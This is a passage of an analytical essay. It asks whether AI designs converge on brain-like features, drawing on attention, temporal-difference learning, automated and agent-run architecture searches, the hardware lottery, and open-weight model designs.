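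Attention came partly from an engineering problem and partly from an observation about human behaviour. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 for machine translation, because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of how his gaze had moved between the two texts when he translated at school, an observation that contains no information about brain circuits. Other researchers have since shown that the attention step is mathematically equivalent to recall in one kind of Hopfield network, but a Hopfield network is only a simplified model of memory.

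For temporal-difference learning, the answer depends on the level. Arthur Samuel used a form of it in a draughts program in the 1950s. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it partly to explain how animals learn in conditioning experiments. Leaving out the usual discount for distant rewards, the learner corrects itself by the error

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and V is the total reward the learner expects from a given moment on. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means one drop of juice is coming. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the monkey's expectation jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives, the reward of 1 cancels the fall in expectation from 1 to 0, and the error is 0. If no juice comes, the error is −1.

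In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behaved in much this way. The neurons fired in a burst at a light that signalled juice, did not react when the expected juice came, and paused when it didn't. Sutton and Barto already knew how animals behave in such experiments when they developed the theory, so its fit to behaviour is partly built in. But they didn't know how these neurons respond, so the fit to dopamine is evidence of convergence. Byrnes is therefore right to treat the theory as an independent discovery at the level of neurons.

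Of these five components, convolution is the most clearly copied from the brain and also one of the most brain-like, while backpropagation, the clearest independent invention, is one of the least. Five cases can't establish a trend, but they do show that a list of brain-like parts in AI would overstate how much of the brain engineers have rediscovered, because it would include parts they copied.

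### Fourteen repeated inventions

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to count how often AI researchers have invented the same thing. The study lists 14 architectural traits that at least three research groups introduced in different areas of application. Five of them had five origins each:

- attention
- gating
- normalisation, which keeps a layer's activity within a standard range
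- positional encoding, which marks where each item stands in a sequence
- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones

Spiro also applied a stricter rule that the inventions must have no authors in common. Attention, normalisation and gating still had four origins each.

But people who have never written a paper together can still read each other's papers. For example, an influential 2015 program that used attention to caption pictures was openly based on the previous year's translation work. Spiro accepts that ideas spread through conferences and preprints, and treats the counts as upper bounds. The same problem affects the study's more striking estimate that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology. Spiro takes this as a measure of how much directed search speeds up convergence, but the difference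 could equally be due to researchers talking to one another, since species don't.

Even when groups invent the same component independently, the reason might be their shared training method more than the demands of intelligence. Gating and normalisation both help to stop training signals from dying away or growing out of control in deep networks. Any group that trains deep networks with backpropagation will meet this problem, but a brain that learns differently might not. Normalisation has a counterpart in animals, since neurons in many sensory areas respond less when their neighbours are active. This likeness is stronger evidence of convergence with brains than the number of groups that thought of normalisation.

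Most of Spiro's study compares the effects of changes to networks with the effects of mutations in organisms. It collects 935 experiments in which researchers removed or changed one part of a network and measured the effect. Of the 568 complete removals, 68 per cent made the network worse, 19 per cent made little difference and 13 per cent improved it. In the organisms, 3 to 5 per cent of mutations are beneficial, but the overall distribution of effects has a similar shape. Spiro concludes that the fitness landscape determines this distribution, regardless of the kind of search.

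The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Spiro had to reconstruct the pattern for most of the organisms from published summaries. Random changes to ordinary software also produce many harmful effects and a few very large ones, so the shape may be common to any system with many interacting parts. Two landscapes can also have the same share of harmful steps but entirely different designs at their peaks.

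### What brains and computers share

Solé and Seoane think that brains and computers are alike partly because engineers copied brains and partly because constraints leave few workable designs. One of their examples is the threshold unit, which responds only when its combined input is strong enough. Engineers took this from neurons, so its presence in AI is not independent evidence of convergence. But the genes in a cell also influence one another in a threshold-like way, even in organisms that have never had neurons. Thresholds may recur because they are an easy way to turn many signals into one decision.

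Another example concerns wiring. Engineers noticed decades ago that the number of connections C between a block of a chip and the rest of the chip follows a pattern called Rent's rule:

C = k × N^p

Under Rent's rule, a block of N elements in a circuit has about kN^p connections to the rest of the circuit, where k is the average number of connections per element and p is between 0 and 1. Solé and Seoane give a p of about 0.8 for both brains and chips. A block ten times as large then has only about 6.3 times as many outside connections, because a larger share of the wiring stays within the block. The nervous system of the nematode worm and the human cortex both follow the rule. Chip designers didn't copy it from brains. Both probably follow it because they benefit from keeping wires short. This is good evidence of convergence, but only in the layout of physical hardware. A chip that follows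 Rent's rule can run any neural network, brain-like or not.

Researchers also find similarities to brains in the activity of trained networks. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained a recurrent network to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three inputs had been positive or negative. The network developed a stable pattern of activity for each of the eight possible combinations. Unstable points lay between these patterns, where a small push determined which pattern the activity settled into. Researchers have used networks of this kind to explain recordings from animals making decisions, and the similarity came from training rather than from the designer.

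The "roads not taken" in the paper's subtitle are mostly abilities that evolution had produced and AI had not. In 2022 Solé and Seoane listed language with full grammar, memory of one's own past, imagining the future, inferring what others are thinking, and learning from others. They argued that larger layered networks would not be enough to produce these abilities, and that AI would probably need bodies and something like evolution. Language models have since learned to use language fluently and handle many unfamiliar problems without bodies or anything like evolution.

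Solé and Seoane also ask whether a mind could work without threshold units or layers. They suspect the range of possible minds is narrow, because they think birds, octopuses and mammals have fairly similar minds despite having very different brains. They place animals and machines in a space of possible designs, with axes for computing ability, autonomy and social interaction, and point out that large regions are empty. But a region may be empty because nothing there can work or because no search has reached it, and the map alone doesn't show which.

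### Automated search, with and without human parts

In early automated architecture searches, people supplied the layers and the rules for joining them. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random from such spaces and stopped unpromising training runs early. On two standard tests, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. Random selection doesn't favor good designs, so most of the credit for any result, brain-like or not, belongs to the people who filled the space with good ones.

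*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave its search far less help. The search built programs from 65 mathematical operations, nearly all of which people learn by the end of high school. The researchers excluded derivatives and all concepts from machine learning. Every program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers, and all three began empty. The search repeatedly took a few programs at random, copied the best one, made a random change to the copy and deleted the oldest program in the population.

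In one experiment, the search evolved a two-layer neural network together with the backpropagation code to train it. Two conditions made this easier: a network of the same kind had generated the data, and the researchers allowed only operations that such networks use. The evolved code is also not very brain-like, because it sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, which is hard for a brain to do.

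The researchers then allowed all the operations and had the search look for programs that classify small photographs. The best program it found was 84.1 per cent accurate, against 82.2 per cent for a two-layer network that people had designed. The program added noise to its inputs, multiplied them together, rescaled its learning steps and combined the weights from different stages of training, all of which were techniques researchers already knew.

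Real and colleagues also replayed evolution 30 times under each of several conditions, always starting from the two-layer network. When the programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of the 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, but none did with 800. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with only 3 of 30 when training was ten times as long. Since every run had the same starting point, the task explains these differences. However, the runs converged on the methods of human engineers, not on anything peculiar to brains.

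Human choices shaped even this search. Its programs received one example at a time and had no loops, so a deep network could arise only if each layer evolved separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge that such choices prevented the search from finding some kinds of algorithm.

Google DeepMind researchers have searched for new reinforcement learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) treated it as an open question whether a search could find alternatives to temporal-difference learning. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) described a much larger search. The agents made predictions that had no set meaning, and a separate network served as the learning rule, determining how the agents should update those predictions and their behaviour. The search adjusted this network to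 increase the agents' reward. The researchers chose the form of the rule in advance, along with the use of backpropagation and a conventional estimate of how good each action was.

The best-known version of the rule scored 13.86 on a set of Atari games, where 1 is human level, according to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It beat human-designed rules and also worked on games outside the search. Some of its predictions tracked large upcoming rewards, much as dopamine neurons do. Others tracked how undecided the agent's future choices would be. Neuroscientists could look for a similar signal in animals, as they did for temporal-difference errors, but for now only part of the rule is known to resemble the brain.

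### AI agents as architects

In newer searches, many of which concern linear attention, language models propose the designs. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead summarises the earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, and researchers compete to improve how this memory stores and corrects information.

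In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models run 1,773 experiments, starting from a linear-attention design called DeltaNet. They selected 105 designs that beat the existing ones in their tests. The strongest sent information along several parallel paths and used gates or routers to set how much each path contributed.

The system had a library of about 150 entries from roughly 100 human papers, which may explain some of its apparent convergence on gating. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify where the design ideas came from, and it attributed 51.7 per cent to that library. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a search with a library of the same size. Early finds also shaped later ones. About 78 per cent of the selected designs that appeared after the 900th experiment were direct modifications of a design from before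 it.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 agents, all copies of the model GPT-6 Astra. Each was briefed on a different field, such as data compression or signal filtering. The agents could change only the memory component of an existing design, Gated DeltaNet-2. People had fixed the network's depth, its width and the small network inside each layer. The agents trained and tested 63 designs in 80 rounds.

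The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, has two memories. One stores links between items, and its output depends on the current token. The other, which the agents added, supplies the same background information whatever the token is. When the combined prediction is wrong, the background memory changes first, and the memory that stores links then learns from the remaining error. In larger networks, with about 1.3 billion weights, this design had a better average than Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test.

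Brains also learn from prediction errors, but the original design already did this. Its learning rule goes back to the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff in 1960. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed essentially the same rule to explain animal conditioning. This match between engineering and psychology is a better example of convergence than anything the 16 agents added.

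In Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a team without the briefings stopped improving after round 22. In round 68, the full team found a design that scored almost twice as high. Different starting ideas seem to have helped the search escape a local optimum, although each kind of team ran only once, so luck may account for part of the gap. When the agents had to improve only text prediction, they arrived at a different design that was worse at most other things.

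In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent run about 100 experiments on an unusual vision transformer. The agent used simple hill climbing, keeping each change that improved the results and reversing all others. Its first change, adding the small network that ordinary transformers have in every layer, produced about 80 per cent of the improvement on the first set of images. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a program by Karpathy that also keeps only the changes that improve results, using five-minute training runs.

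The agent then behaved like a population stuck on a peak. It never returned to a design it had discarded, and after a bold idea failed, it went back to small changes. Near the end, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a different kind of design but then proposed another variation on the current one.

Safdar and Saadeldin list several known results that the agent "independently rediscovered", for example that a deep network does better than a wide one of the same size. The agent had not looked up the relevant papers, but its language model had probably learned from many like them. The best evidence of independence is the agent's experimental finding that a single attention step in each layer worked better in this design, whereas transformers usually run several side by side.

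In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model chooses the starting design and the space of alternatives, and a conventional algorithm then searches that space. This removes the human designer but not the influence of the human-written papers the model learned from.

Each of these AI-run searches varied a small part of a network or began from a transformer, so none could have found the brain's large-scale plan. The absence of anything like a hippocampus in their results is therefore no evidence against convergence. The gates they favoured are not much evidence for it either.

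### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. By the end of the 1980s researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, but the processors of the time ran them slowly. The field took off around 2012, after researchers began to use graphics chips, which were designed for video games and happened to be good at multiplying large tables of numbers.

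The dominance of transformers is an example of path dependence. Transformers suit graphics chips because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas older recurrent networks had to process them in order. Now that transformers dominate, companies design chips and software for them, which makes any alternative more expensive to try. Spiking networks suit graphics chips poorly because most of their units are inactive at any moment, and a chip that processes whole tables of numbers saves little time when most entries are zero.

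Automated searches make the hardware lottery explicit by rejecting designs that train too slowly. Xu and colleagues stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. Liu and colleagues rejected designs that needed more than 1.2 times the baseline's training time, and required every proposal to include a form that chips could compute in parallel. Both searches would have ruled out a more brain-like memory that ran three times as slowly, however well it worked.

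So the absence of a brain feature from AI doesn't show that the feature is useless for intelligence, nor does the use of attention in almost every large model show that it is the best way to use context. But the available hardware does affect what developers will find, since they have to run their designs on chips they can buy. A cheap chip for spiking networks could change the direction of the search without any new discovery about intelligence.

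### Open-weight models compared with a brain

Some companies publish the weights and designs of their models, so outsiders can compare the models with a brain. Many of the large models these companies released in 2025 are transformers with a "mixture of experts". Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them, or 3 per cent, for any one token.

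Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their experts for each token, and brains also keep most of their neurons quiet most of the time. Both probably do this for economy, since neural activity uses energy and computation costs developers money. But a model's router switches whole blocks on and off, which suits the chips, and developers do not assign the experts to separate functions such as memory or planning.

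Some models combine the two kinds of attention. Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from 2025, have three layers of linear attention for every layer of ordinary attention. The ordinary layers keep a separate entry for every earlier token, which no brain is known to do. The linear layers keep a limited memory that changes as the model reads, a little like temporary changes in synapses. Researchers were still refining such designs in late 2026, when Liu and colleagues tested theirs against the linear attention in Kimi Linear.

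| Level | Published designs | Likeness to a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical parts | Digital chips that multiply tables of numbers in timed steps | Very low |
| Learning rules | Backpropagation during training; in linear attention, a temporary memory that errors correct | Low, apart from error correction |
| Large-scale plan | Dozens of similar layers with routers and experts; no separate steering part | Low |
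| Representations | Learned mainly from text | Partial |
| Behaviour | Fluent language, reasoning and work with tools | High on many tasks, but partly copied from people |

The likeness is greatest in behaviour and representations and lowest at the three levels of architecture.

### What current abilities show

Liu and colleagues' agents proposed designs, reviewed one another's ideas, wrote the code and drew lessons from failed experiments. OpenAI does not publish the design of GPT-6 Astra, so this success can't directly show which wiring is enough for such work. Xu and colleagues' study is more useful here because they repeated a shorter version of their search twice with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from a company known for publishing its designs. The two runs reached similar scores. The demanding work of designing and testing neural networks evidently does not require spikes, a hippocampus or a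 brainstem.

Whether such systems have general intelligence depends partly on abilities that remain in dispute. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills. If developers train a finished language model only on new material, it may forget old material, a problem that psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Developers can reduce the forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but people can learn a new job without restudying what they learned in school.

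Agents can apparently carry forward some of what they learn from experience as written notes. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their team whose agents lost their private notes and histories after each round but could still read the shared results. Its best design scored 0.56, compared with 1.04 for the full team. The brain, too, does some of its learning without lasting changes in its connections. Solé and Seoane describe research suggesting that the prefrontal cortex can adapt to a new situation within a few examples through changes in its activity alone.

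But an agent with a record of past results can still fail to notice when they no longer apply. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept a detailed log, yet when it moved to a larger network and a harder set of images, it reused training settings that now hurt performance. It rechecked them only after a person told it to. A human researcher might make the same mistake, so this does not prove that the agent lacked an ability people have.

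The other disputed ability is learning from little data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the 100 million words that a child might hear. The comparison is imperfect because a child also learns from sight, touch and action, evolution has already shaped the child's brain, and the child is not trying to learn every language and profession at once. Once trained, a model can often learn a new task from a few examples, but critics reply that it had already seen millions of similar tasks.

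A shortage of data may push developers towards new designs, but not necessarily towards the brain's. In Real and colleagues' experiment, it led only to added noise, not to a structure resembling the hippocampus.
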